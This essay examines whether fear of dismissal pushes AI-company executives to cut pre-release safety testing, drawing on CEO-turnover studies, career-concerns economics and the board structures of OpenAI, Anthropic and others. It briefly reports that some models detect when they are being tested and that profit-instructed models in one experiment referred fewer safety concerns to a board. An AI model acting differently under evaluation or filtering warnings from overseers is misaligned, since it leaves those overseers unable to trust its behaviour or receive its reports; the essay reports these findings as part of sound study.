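# How executive job insecurity shapes safety decisions at competing AI companies

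## Safety margins, release decisions and the executive's own stake

Executive job insecurity is the risk that a company's owners or directors will force out its executives, weighted by what those executives would lose. At companies that build advanced AI models, executives also decide when to release a model and how much to test it first, so a threat to their jobs may affect safety. Researchers have studied similar pressures in older industries, but no known study measures the effect inside an AI company.

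In a hypothetical case, a company has finished training a model that customers are waiting for. The safety team wants four more weeks to find out whether the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, but a rival will probably launch in two. The chief executive was late with the previous model, the directors complained, and some of them have begun to talk about a successor. If the company waits, it may lose customers and the chief executive may lose the job. The question is whether the risk to the chief executive's job determines whether the safety team gets its four weeks.

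### What the four weeks would buy

A *release decision* is the choice to deploy a model now, delay it, restrict it or withhold it. The *safety margin* is the testing time, safeguards, staff and computing power that a company devotes to safety beyond what it needs to comply with the law and make the product good enough to sell. The size of this margin is largely up to the company.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes most of what goes into a release decision. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. Some companies also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safeguards include training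 the model to refuse harmful requests, vetting users and watching for misuse. The company can also release the model to a small group first, or offer it only through an online service that the company controls, so it can step in if something goes wrong.

Most of this work can be done more or less thoroughly, which makes it easy to cut back. Red-team results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. A company could halve the rounds and still say truthfully that it had red-teamed the model. Bengio and colleagues note that flaws often escape red teams with limited access or resources, so a clean result doesn't prove much.

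A hurried executive is unlikely to cut safety work that helps sell the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of chatbots that present invented claims as fact. Customers notice, so a company that fixes the problem gains on its rivals. Work to prevent rare catastrophes that no customer has yet experienced brings no such reward, so this part of the safety margin is the most exposed to pressure.

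### Who can see the margin

Anyone can look up a launch date, a revenue figure or a score on a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models. Benchmark scores can mislead, because models sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut, but there is no public record at all of a test that a company decided not to run. Bengio and colleagues report that developers don't disclose much of what they know about safety problems found during development and results of internal evaluations. They also find no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Even full disclosure would be of limited help, because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

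Directors have the right to ask questions that outsiders cannot, but they still depend largely on what management brings them, and software may increasingly select that material. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models read one document per trial in a simplified corporate scenario and judged whether the matter needed the board's attention. Models with a profit-oriented instruction referred fewer borderline safety concerns to the board. An equally forceful instruction to put safety first produced no shift, which counts against the idea that the models were just following instructions. The experiment shows one way warnings can fail to reach a board, but it does not measure how many real boards miss them this way.

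Without outside inspection, the people judging an executive can see a delay far better than they can see what it achieved. Inspection could narrow that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

### Owners, the public and the executive

Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. A principal hands decisions to an agent, who has different aims and usually knows more about the situation. The classic account is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's "Theory of the Firm" (1976), which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites when discussing AI. Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of the arrangement into what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because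 the agent's choices still differ from those the principal would have wanted.

At an AI company, the chief executive is the agent and the owners are the principals. The public bears much of the harm if a model goes wrong, but it did not hire the executive and cannot dismiss one. Some companies take on a duty to consider the public's interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, explains that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. This duty requires the company to consider more people's interests, but it gives most of those people no power over the executive's job.

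The threat of dismissal normally helps solve a principal-agent problem by giving the executive a reason to serve the owners. With safety, it can go wrong in two ways. Owners with a long view might want the four weeks of testing, because a catastrophe could destroy the company. But if they can see only that the launch was late, they may punish the executive for doing what they wanted. Alternatively, the owners may prefer speed, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The threat of dismissal then works as the owners intend but puts the public at risk. Better information for directors would help only in the first case.

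Short time horizons make both worse. The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, observes that management posts are "only held for a few years at a time", while companies must satisfy investors every quarter. Suppose a kind of accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. A manager who stays for five years has about a 95 per cent chance of leaving before it happens, but will still be in the job when the launch date arrives.

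A dismissed executive loses salary and bonus, though a severance payment may offset part of the loss. They may also lose unvested shares, which they do not yet own. They keep vested shares, so a wealthy founder can remain wealthy after losing the post. The loss of status is harder to value in money, and a public dismissal may hurt the executive's chances of finding an equally good post. Executives at AI companies can also lose influence over the technology. Leaders of these companies have described advanced AI as something that could transform civilisation or end it, and Trout argues that they appear to mean it. To someone who holds that view, losing a say in how AI develops could matter more than any sum of money.

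*Job insecurity* is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the board or owners force the executive out and *L* is the value the executive places on these losses. Only the part of *p* that depends on the release decision can influence that decision. Suppose *L* is $50 million, and the chance of dismissal is 4 per cent after an on-time launch and 10 per cent after a late one. The delay then costs the executive an expected $3 million, which does not appear in the company's accounts. An executive who faces a 10 per cent chance either way is less secure than one who launches on time and faces 4 per cent, but has no personal reason to hurry.

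### Why a secure executive might also spend too little

A company can underspend on safety even if nobody there fears for their job. Bengio and colleagues set out the general argument. Many AI harms fall on people who neither made nor bought the product. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not bear. Harm may also be delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace to a particular design choice, and it is uncertain how much courts will make developers pay. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore spend less on safety than society would want, which economists call a market failure.

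Trout adds two reasons that concern the industry as a whole. The first is that safety research is expensive to start and easy for others to learn from, so the company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. The second is reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, including operators who had nothing to do with it. If an AI accident would damage the AI industry in the same way, a careless company puts every company's reputation at risk but bears only part of the loss.

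*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, however, may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the risk of underinvestment lies with the model developer, which also makes the release decision.

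There is little evidence on the size of the shortfall. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 per cent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have more priority or much more, but this is informed opinion about research in general and does not show how much any company should spend before a launch. For job insecurity, the argument provides only a baseline. Fear of dismissal matters only if it moves the safety margin away from where these forces would have left it anyway.

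### Rivals, bosses and convictions

Discussions of AI companies often conflate three pressures that call for different remedies: pressure on the company from rivals, pressure on the executive from people who can fire them, and the executive's own beliefs and ambitions.

Competition threatens an AI company no matter who runs it. A company that delays for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and AI leaders say they are in this position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the choice as slowing down and risking falling behind, or pressing ahead and risking loss of control. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, argued that the companies must coordinate to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei's proposals for limits also rely on the industry acting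 together, as Umoh (2026) noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

The clearest statement that the personal threat of dismissal affects executives' safety decisions comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that he believed each of the main AI chief executives "wants to disarm" but could not do so alone, because investors would fire them. Some had said so publicly and others had told him in private, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. His account is second-hand, and the executives have a motive to blame their investors. The account also does not isolate the effect of job insecurity, because in the version Fortune (2026) carried, competitors would overtake the executives and investors would oust them. If competition alone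 was enough to stop them from disarming, job security would not change their decisions.

A chief executive's job security is hard to separate from the company's competitive position, because chief executives often lose their jobs when the company falls behind and investors lose patience. In 2025, Trout described start-ups spending money so fast that a stall would probably end in closure or a forced sale to owners who wanted faster growth. Few chief executives would expect to keep their jobs after either.

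Anthropic's case helps, in part, to separate the pressure of competition from executives' fear of losing their jobs. Under the structure in its filing, a company belonging to the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. An independent trust elects most of the directors, so the founders can still be challenged, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving them largely in charge indefinitely. He also counts $131 billion on hand, which puts the company a long way from Trout's desperate start-up. Yet by his reading, Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own AI research. Competition seems to constrain the company even though neither bankruptcy nor a shareholder revolt is close. One filing, written to attract investors, is weak evidence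 of how its leaders would treat a particular model, but it does count against attributing everything to fear of dismissal.

Executives may also release models quickly for reasons unrelated to job insecurity. Amodei writes that he works on AI because it could cure most major diseases, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also argues that declining to build AI might leave it to authoritarian governments. Someone with these beliefs could release a model quickly without fearing a board, and so could someone who wanted to win, so outsiders may not be able to infer the motive from the launch date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discusses Amodei's call for a slowdown alongside the fact that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

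### Would a safe job change the decision?

Isolating the effect of job insecurity means asking whether the executive would choose differently if nobody could remove them over this release. The rival's launch, the company's finances, and the executive's shareholding and beliefs all stay the same.

A chief executive must decide whether to give the safety team four weeks to test a model before release. If the chief executive would release it at once even with a secure job, because customers would otherwise leave or because the tests seem unnecessary, then job insecurity did not cause the hurry and a stronger employment contract would not fix it. If a secure job would lead the chief executive to grant the four weeks, job insecurity was reducing the company's safety margin. But a chief executive who expects the board to dismiss anyone responsible for a serious accident may be careful for that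 very reason, and might test less once the threat had gone.

Trout tries a similar thought experiment about limited liability. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. His gut answer is no, and he concludes that other forces must be influencing them. The question is a good one, but a gut answer is weak evidence, and so are guesses about what executives would do if nobody could fire them.

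Comparing companies is not enough to show how job security affects safety decisions. A founder who controls the votes and a hired manager whom the board can dismiss differ in job security, but they probably also differ in wealth, temperament and reasons for running the company. If the founder tests products for longer, any of these differences could be the cause. Better evidence would come from cases where an executive's job security changed for reasons unrelated to the executive or the product.

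## Who can remove the leaders of AI companies, and how often chief executives are dismissed

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, found that boards or owners of S&P 1500 companies forced out 2.8 per cent of chief executives a year between 1993 and 2010. The index covers large, medium-sized and small listed American firms. The risk rose to 7.3 per cent at a company whose shares had done worse over three years than those of 95 per cent of the sample, after adjusting for its industry.

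These figures suggest that one late launch threatens an executive's job less than in the earlier example, where a delay raised the chance of dismissal from 4 to 10 per cent. Share performance near the very bottom raises the risk only 4.5 percentage points above the average, and a four-week delay would rarely push the shares down that far. If dismissal would cost the executive $50 million, the added risk amounts to an expected loss of $2.25 million. A board might punish the delay without waiting for the shares to fall, but the study does not measure that.

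### Departures that only look voluntary

The 2.8 per cent figure is probably too low. Companies do not have to explain why a chief executive left, and both sides usually want the departure to look voluntary, so researchers use rules to classify departures. The most widely used set, devised by Robert Parrino in 1997, relies on press reports, the executive's age and the time between the announcement and the exit. Under these rules, almost every departure after the age of 60 counts as voluntary. Yet "voluntary" departures are twice as common at the worst-performing companies as at the best (13.7 per cent a year against 6.8 per cent).

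Jenter and Lewellen get round the problem by ignoring who made the decision. They ask how many departures would not have happened if results had been good, and call these performance-induced. Their simpler method assumes that departures from the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with results, so that any higher rate elsewhere must come from worse performance:

*P*(induced) = (*P*(all) − *P*(other)) / (1 − *P*(other))

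Here *P*(all) is the total departure rate at a given level of performance, and *P*(other) is the rate among the top tenth of performers. The denominator allows for executives who would have left that year anyway. In the bottom tenth, 18.7 per cent of chief executives left in a year, compared with 7.7 per cent in the top tenth, so the formula gives (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12 per cent.

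By this method, an estimated 4.4 per cent of chief executives across all companies leave each year because of poor results, making up 38 per cent of all departures. A second method, which allows for some such departures even at the top companies, gives 6.4 per cent and 55 per cent.

The gap between the measures grows over time. At a constant 2.8 per cent a year, a chief executive has a 13 per cent chance of being forced out within five years. At 6.4 per cent, the chance of leaving because of poor results is 28 per cent. The higher figure includes people who quit voluntarily, so the risk of being dismissed for poor results probably lies between the two.

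When deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, boards also gave performance three years earlier about a third of the weight of performance one year earlier, and they mostly ignored anything older. If AI companies' boards behave the same way, a chief executive can't expect a good record from several years ago to make the board much more patient about a late launch now.

### Bad luck and reluctant boards

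Studies disagree on whether boards blame chief executives for slumps that hit the whole industry, which in theory they should not do. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, examined 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards do blame them. The probability of forced turnover doubled when an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th. *Luck and CEO Turnover* concludes instead that boards judge chief executives against others in the same industry, and that few if any lose their jobs through bad luck.

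If Jenter and Kanaan are right, a fall in AI shares would put every AI chief executive at greater risk of dismissal, however well each had done. If boards instead look only at performance relative to rivals, no chief executive should lose their job over a delay that every company shares, but one whose company delayed alone still could.

Boards may also react to differences in performance that mean almost nothing. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) compares companies whose shareholders made a tiny gain over the year with companies whose shareholders made a tiny loss. Chief executives in the first group were 1.9 percentage points less likely to be dismissed, a large difference given the average dismissal rate of 2.9 per cent. The study looked only at share returns, but a launch date could work in a similar way, because an executive visibly either meets it or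 misses it.

Boards dismiss few chief executives, which is odd given how much a poor one can cost. *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against the cost. The model matches the low rate of forced turnover only if the average board acts as if replacing its chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this cost to entrenchment, meaning that directors have reasons for keeping the chief executive that shareholders do not share, such as friendship.

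The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gave much larger averages from the same work, with $1 billion for entrenchment and $300 million for direct costs such as severance. The estimates are too far apart to establish what a dismissal costs, although in both, directors' reluctance accounts for more of the cost than the real expense does. Jenter and Lewellen's results suggest that boards are less reluctant than Taylor's model implies, because he fitted it to recorded dismissals and boards may have quietly pushed out many of the executives who seemed to retire.

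### The counts for 2025 and 2026

Many chief executives left in 2025, but there is little sign that boards became much quicker to dismiss them. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) reports 168 new chief executives, the most since 2010. That is about 11 per cent of the index, slightly below the 11.7 per cent of chief executives who left each year in Jenter and Lewellen's older sample. Both figures include ordinary retirements.

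Poor results do not explain the increase either. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that turnover among the better-performing three-quarters of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from 7 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025. Among the worst-performing quarter, it fell slightly, to 14 per cent. The report points to succession plans that boards had put off.

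Two executive recruitment firms report opposite trends in chief executive turnover in technology. Spencer Stuart counted 33 new chief executives in technology, media and telecommunications in 2025, up from 18 in 2024. It says investors and boards had less patience with leaders who were slow to adapt their companies to AI, but it does not show how many left for that reason. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, which covers the main share indices of several countries, found a record 234 departures overall in 2025, but departures in technology halved from 40 to 20. One of the firm's advisers said boards did not want to change leaders while so much else was changing. The two counts cover different companies, so both could be right.

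O'Kelley and Combe, in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, report 101 chief executive departures worldwide in the first half of 2026, the fewest for a first half in nine years of records. In the S&P 500, the number fell from 36 to 30. They suggest that rising share prices may have eased the pressure. Activist investors, who buy shares to push for changes, still ran many campaigns, but only 3 per cent sought a change of management. According to Russell Reynolds Associates, a record 32 chief executives resigned in 2025 within a year of an activist campaign.

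Some dismissals are unrelated to products or profits. The risk of being dismissed for misconduct, for example, gives an executive no reason to hurry a release. *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (Ewen, 2026) reports 17 departures linked to alleged professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, compared with five in all of 2025.

A case from November 2026 also shows how hard departures are to classify. Jensen Huang left as chief executive of Nvidia over his personal conduct, and the company soon reinstated him. Ewen's article describes a resignation, while Scripps News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026) puts him among executives who were forced out. Nvidia mainly makes the chips that AI companies use, so the case has little to do with decisions about releasing models.

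### Who chooses the directors

In most American companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive's job security therefore depends largely on who chooses the board. Several AI companies reserve board seats for a body that investors do not control, or have *dual-class shares*, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others.

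| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who holds the votes | Who could remove the chief executive | Are the shares listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation, for board appointments | The board, whose members the foundation can replace | Confidential filing in June 2026, with timing then undecided |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; stockholders elect the rest | The seven co-founders' company has 50.1% of general votes | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
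| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half in 2025 | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | Yes |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg has a majority | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Yes |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Shareholders | Elon Musk has a majority | The board, but Musk can replace its members | Yes, since 2026 |
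| Microsoft | Shareholders | No one has control | The board | Yes |

These arrangements limit how far the historical dismissal rates apply to AI companies, because most of the chief executives in the older studies probably had no such protection. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

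### OpenAI

Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models, and it can remove them at any time. The foundation held only about a quarter of the company's equity after the reorganisation. Microsoft held slightly more but got no power to appoint the board.

The foundation is an example of a *mission guardian*, a body inside a company's structure that can put the company's stated purpose above investors' wishes. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, but he doesn't have the votes to protect himself from such a body. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in 2023, though he returned within days. When the new structure began, the foundation and the company had almost the same board members, and Altman was on both boards. The foundation's power to replace the company's directors is therefore a less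 independent check than it appears.

A stock market listing would give OpenAI's investors a public share price by which to judge Altman, but not necessarily the power to dismiss him. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported the first formal step towards a listing, a confidential SEC filing, on 8 June 2026. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not decided on the timing. Because the filing was confidential, it did not show the public whether the foundation would keep its powers or whether Altman would get special voting rights.

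### Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and can remove them. The co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, but in board elections those votes count only towards the seats the trust does not fill.

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. A split would therefore give public shareholders a real say over the remaining seats, but not control of the board, because the trust's seats are a majority.

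Dario Amodei is therefore well protected from ordinary investors but not from the trust. Its trustees could elect directors willing to replace him, and the founders' 50.1 per cent would not stop them. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and one of the five seats was empty in October 2026.

If the trustees use their power as the company says they should, Dario Amodei has less reason to fear dismissal over a cautious delay than over a reckless release. This is an inference from the rules, since nobody has tried to use the trust to remove a chief executive. The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally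 requires independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

The founders' special votes end if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in their company. Anthropic would then adopt a *staggered board*, on which directors serve three-year terms and only some stand for election each year, so shareholders would need longer to replace them. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Anthropic's leaders could still answer to the trust long after the founders had gone.

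### Controlling founders and hired chief executives

Zuckerberg and Musk are *controlling founders*, meaning founders with enough votes to stop other shareholders from removing them. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could use his majority to replace them. Musk could do the same at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares later that year. Other investors can still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money, which may be a serious threat to a company that needs billions for data centres.

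Investors cannot directly fire the chief executives of Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic, which weakens Stuart Russell's claim that they would fire the main AI chief executives for ceasing to race. They lack the votes at Meta and SpaceX, while a nonprofit or a trust can change most of the board at OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors might still pressure those bodies or threaten to withhold money, but this endangers a chief executive's job less directly than Russell's account suggests. A founder who says investors leave no choice may therefore be describing a risk to the company or its share price rather than to the founder's own job.

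Founders as a group are less secure than their reputation suggests. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards openly forced out founders less often than other chief executives, but that founders were about as likely as the others to leave because of poor results. The study does not separate founders with voting control from those without it. Its result may be a useful guide to a founder like Altman, who has no controlling block of votes, but it is of little use for judging the position of Zuckerberg, who does.

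Satya Nadella of Microsoft is the closest match to the chief executives in the older studies. He is a hired manager, each ordinary Microsoft share carries one vote, and no shareholder has close to a majority of the votes. The average dismissal rate is still only a starting point for estimating his risk, because Microsoft is much larger than most of the companies in those studies.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, was also hired, but outside investors have less power over him. Google's founders, Page and Brin, hold shares with ten votes each. The other shareholders cannot elect a board to remove Pichai if both founders support him, and his record with everyone else may not save him if both want him gone. His job depends more on the founders' opinion of him than on how investors react to each quarter's results.

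### Heads of AI divisions

At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the person running AI development is not the chief executive of the whole company. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, and Alexandr Wang leads AI at Meta. Their companies' chief executives, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg, could replace them without asking shareholders or holding a board vote. Although Hassabis's title is chief executive, he does not answer directly to a board.

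Studies of forced turnover track chief executives, so they give no dismissal rate for division heads. The closest figure is for companies in general, and comes from *Nearly 60% of CEOs plan to replace a senior leader* (Dunham, 2026), which covers plans for the next six months. If each of those chief executives had a team of ten and planned to replace one person, the average team member would face a risk of about 6 per cent in half a year, or 12 per cent in a year, which is four times the recorded rate of forced turnover among chief executives. The team size is a guess, and some of the plans will not be carried out, but the estimate suggests that division heads may be much easier to replace than the chief executives they report to.

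Amazon and Apple both announced changes to their AI leadership in December 2025. Amazon put Peter DeSantis in charge of its most advanced AI models and said that their previous head, Rohit Prasad, would leave. Apple said that John Giannandrea, its head of AI, would retire. Apple had already postponed a major AI upgrade to its Siri assistant, but it did not give the delay as the reason for his retirement in the announcement.

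An executive can also lose authority without being dismissed. In March 2026 Nadella moved responsibility for Microsoft's Copilot assistant away from Mustafa Suleyman, who stayed in a senior post to concentrate on building models. A count of departures would not include this change.

A chief executive whose job is secure can therefore employ a head of AI whose job is not. Zuckerberg has enough votes to stop Meta's other investors from removing him, but he can still dismiss Wang. If Wang's team wanted four more weeks of testing, Wang would have to judge whether asking for them would put his job at risk, while Zuckerberg could agree without risking his own.

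## How fear of dismissal changes the choice of safety margin

When a head of AI asks for four more weeks of testing, the chief executive may judge the head of AI as well as the model. Nobody can observe an executive's ability directly, so employers judge it from results, and a late launch can look like poor management even if the delay was wise. This gives executives an incentive to act in ways that make employers and markets think well of their ability. Economists call this incentive *career concerns*.

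Most of the theory dates from the 1980s and 1990s and deals with investment at ordinary companies. Applied to AI, it suggests that fear of dismissal leads executives to shrink the safety margin under some conditions and to be more careful under others.

### Judging ability from results

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that managers would often behave well without performance contracts, because a poor reputation would cost them future pay. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, built a model of this idea and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions. In the model, employers see a manager's output, which has three parts:

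output = ability + effort + luck

Employers can't observe the manager's effort, and nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability. Employers set each year's pay according to the output they expect, which depends on how able they think the manager is. Extra effort now can therefore raise later pay, because employers may attribute the resulting output to ability.

Employers know this too. They estimate how much effort a manager in that position would make and subtract it before judging ability, so on average they aren't fooled. The manager still has to make the effort, because employers would subtract the usual amount anyway and conclude that a manager who made less was less able. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

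The pressure is greatest when employers know least about an executive's ability. Suppose they start out as unsure about ability as they are about the role of luck in a single year's result. The first result then gets half the weight in their revised estimate, while the tenth gets one-eleventh. A newly appointed executive therefore has far more at stake in one launch than a veteran does. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmstrom's mathematics but left the conclusions essentially the same.

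In the simplest version of the model, the incentive shrinks to zero as employers learn the manager's true ability. Holmstrom also considers ability that changes over time, which makes old results less informative, so managers have to keep proving themselves. This version seems closer to the situation at AI companies, where someone who was good at running a small research group may not be good at running a company with millions of customers. It also fits Jenter and Lewellen's finding that boards mostly ignore results more than three years old.

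Fear of dismissal makes managers work, which isn't bad for the owners. It becomes a problem when managers can improve the results that owners see by neglecting something that owners don't see.

### Why managers inflate results when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, describes managers who can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by selling an asset too early or spending less on looking after customers. Investors use this year's profit to forecast later profits, but they don't see how the managers got it. The managers care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run earnings, perhaps because the company will soon need to issue new shares.

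Stein shows that managers who want a high share price inflate profits even though investors are not fooled. The economist Michael Jensen had argued that they would gain nothing by doing so, because investors cannot be wrong in the same direction for ever. But investors expect some inflation and mark every company's profit down accordingly, so a manager who reported an honest figure would make the company look less profitable than it is. If investors stopped marking profits down, every manager would have a reason to start inflating them again.

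Stein's managers keep moving profit forward until

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*)] × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

where *b* is the amount moved and *c*′(*b*) is what the last dollar of it costs in next year's profit. The discount rate is *r*, the weight that managers put on the current share price is *π*, and *α* measures how strongly current profit affects investors' forecasts. Suppose *r* is 10 per cent, *π* is 0.1 and *α* is 0.5. The managers will then give up $1.83 of next year's profit to show one more dollar this year. Managers who ignored the share price would give up no more than $1.10.

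If *α* is only 0.05, the $1.83 falls to $1.28. Stein uses this to explain why investors tolerate losses at young technology companies, whose current profits are weak evidence about their future. He quotes a joke that analysts of such companies don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive.

An AI developer that is still losing money may feel little pressure over this quarter's profit, but its investors may watch something else. Aghion and Stein (2008) examine companies that must choose between faster growth and higher profit margins while the stock market's emphasis shifts between the two. By extension, an AI executive worried about investors would try to improve whatever figure they were watching. At a young developer, that figure is more likely to be revenue growth or a benchmark score than profit, and an early launch helps with both.

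AI laboratories inside large, profitable companies may be in a different position. Stein argues that merging a research business with a mature one can make matters worse, because research spending reduces the mature company's profits, which investors take seriously. His example is Analog Devices, an American chipmaker that financed small technology firms through a venture capital arm. A change in accounting rules in 1985 made those firms' losses appear in its profit figures for the first time. The arm's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although the company's own research spending kept growing. Stein calls the case only suggestive. He also recognises that a parent with plenty of cash can pay for research without selling new shares, an advantage that Google DeepMind has.

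Managers under this kind of pressure cut spending that investors cannot see. A new factory is easy to identify in the accounts, but money spent on keeping customers loyal looks like any other running cost. Most of the safety margin looks the same, because a month of red-teaming consists largely of salaries and computing time. Stein warns that short-termism is therefore hard to detect from accounts, since managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that accounts record most accurately.

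In an earlier paper, *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, Stein (1988) argues that if shareholders are poorly informed, a temporary fall in profit can leave a company's shares undervalued and attract a takeover bid. Managers who want to keep control then protect current profit even when this harms the company in the long term. At most of the best-known AI companies, a buyer could not take control without the consent of the founders, a foundation or a trust. The threat of takeover therefore matters more at a start-up that is running out of money and has no such protection.

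Managers may favour quick results even when they aren't worried about share prices or takeovers. Narayanan (1985) shows that managers with private information about their options may pick the one that produces results early, because it improves their reputation, and therefore their pay, sooner. The temptation is weaker for experienced managers and those on long contracts, so a newly hired head of AI on a short contract would feel it most. It is also weaker at riskier companies, and many AI companies are risky.

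### How the threat of dismissal can undermine long-term pay

Companies often try to make executives more patient by awarding shares or options that vest only after several years. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, shows how this can backfire if the board may dismiss the executive before the awards vest.

His chief executive divides a fixed sum between a project that produces early results and a more profitable one that takes longer. If the early results are poor, the board brings in someone else, and the executive loses all the unvested options. To be paid, the executive must therefore succeed twice, first to keep the job and then to make the options valuable. The best choice for the executive is the split that maximises

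chance of early success × chance of later success

Suppose the two chances start out equal and money raises either one at the same rate. The executive then puts half the money in each project. Doubling the long-term project's profit doesn't change this split, because it doubles the executive's expected reward however the money is divided. The shareholders would want more than half the money to go into the long-term project.

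Options that vest in four years give an executive a reason to keep a safety margin large enough to prevent an accident in the third year, but only if the executive expects to keep the job that long. If launching early makes keeping the job more likely, the options also give the executive a reason to hurry. Laux finds that long vesting periods work as intended when the board is not going to replace the executive. When it might, letting some options vest early but delaying their sale reduces the problem, but also weakens the incentive to work hard.

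Boards have good reasons to want some early results. In Laux's model, early results show whether the company hired the right person. He compares this to a university that wants ground-breaking research but also encourages a new assistant professor to finish a few smaller projects. In the model in Thakor's *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (2020), managers prefer long projects because they can extract more from the company through them, so a short horizon is best for the owners of some companies.

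An executive at an AI company whose product is behind schedule could falsely claim that it needs more safety testing. A board that accepted every such claim would be easy to deceive. Pressure for early results protects the owners against this deception, but it also penalises an executive whose product does need more testing, unless the board can tell the two cases apart.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when fear of dismissal leads an executive to cut testing. The inputs are invented for illustration, and no study has estimated them for an AI company.

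A board dismisses its chief executive if a review finds performance below a threshold. Performance depends partly on luck, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let *m* be how far expected performance lies above the threshold, in standard deviations. The chance of passing the review is Φ(*m*), the share of the distribution below *m*. The height of the curve at *m*, φ(*m*), is the rate at which the chance of passing changes with *m*.

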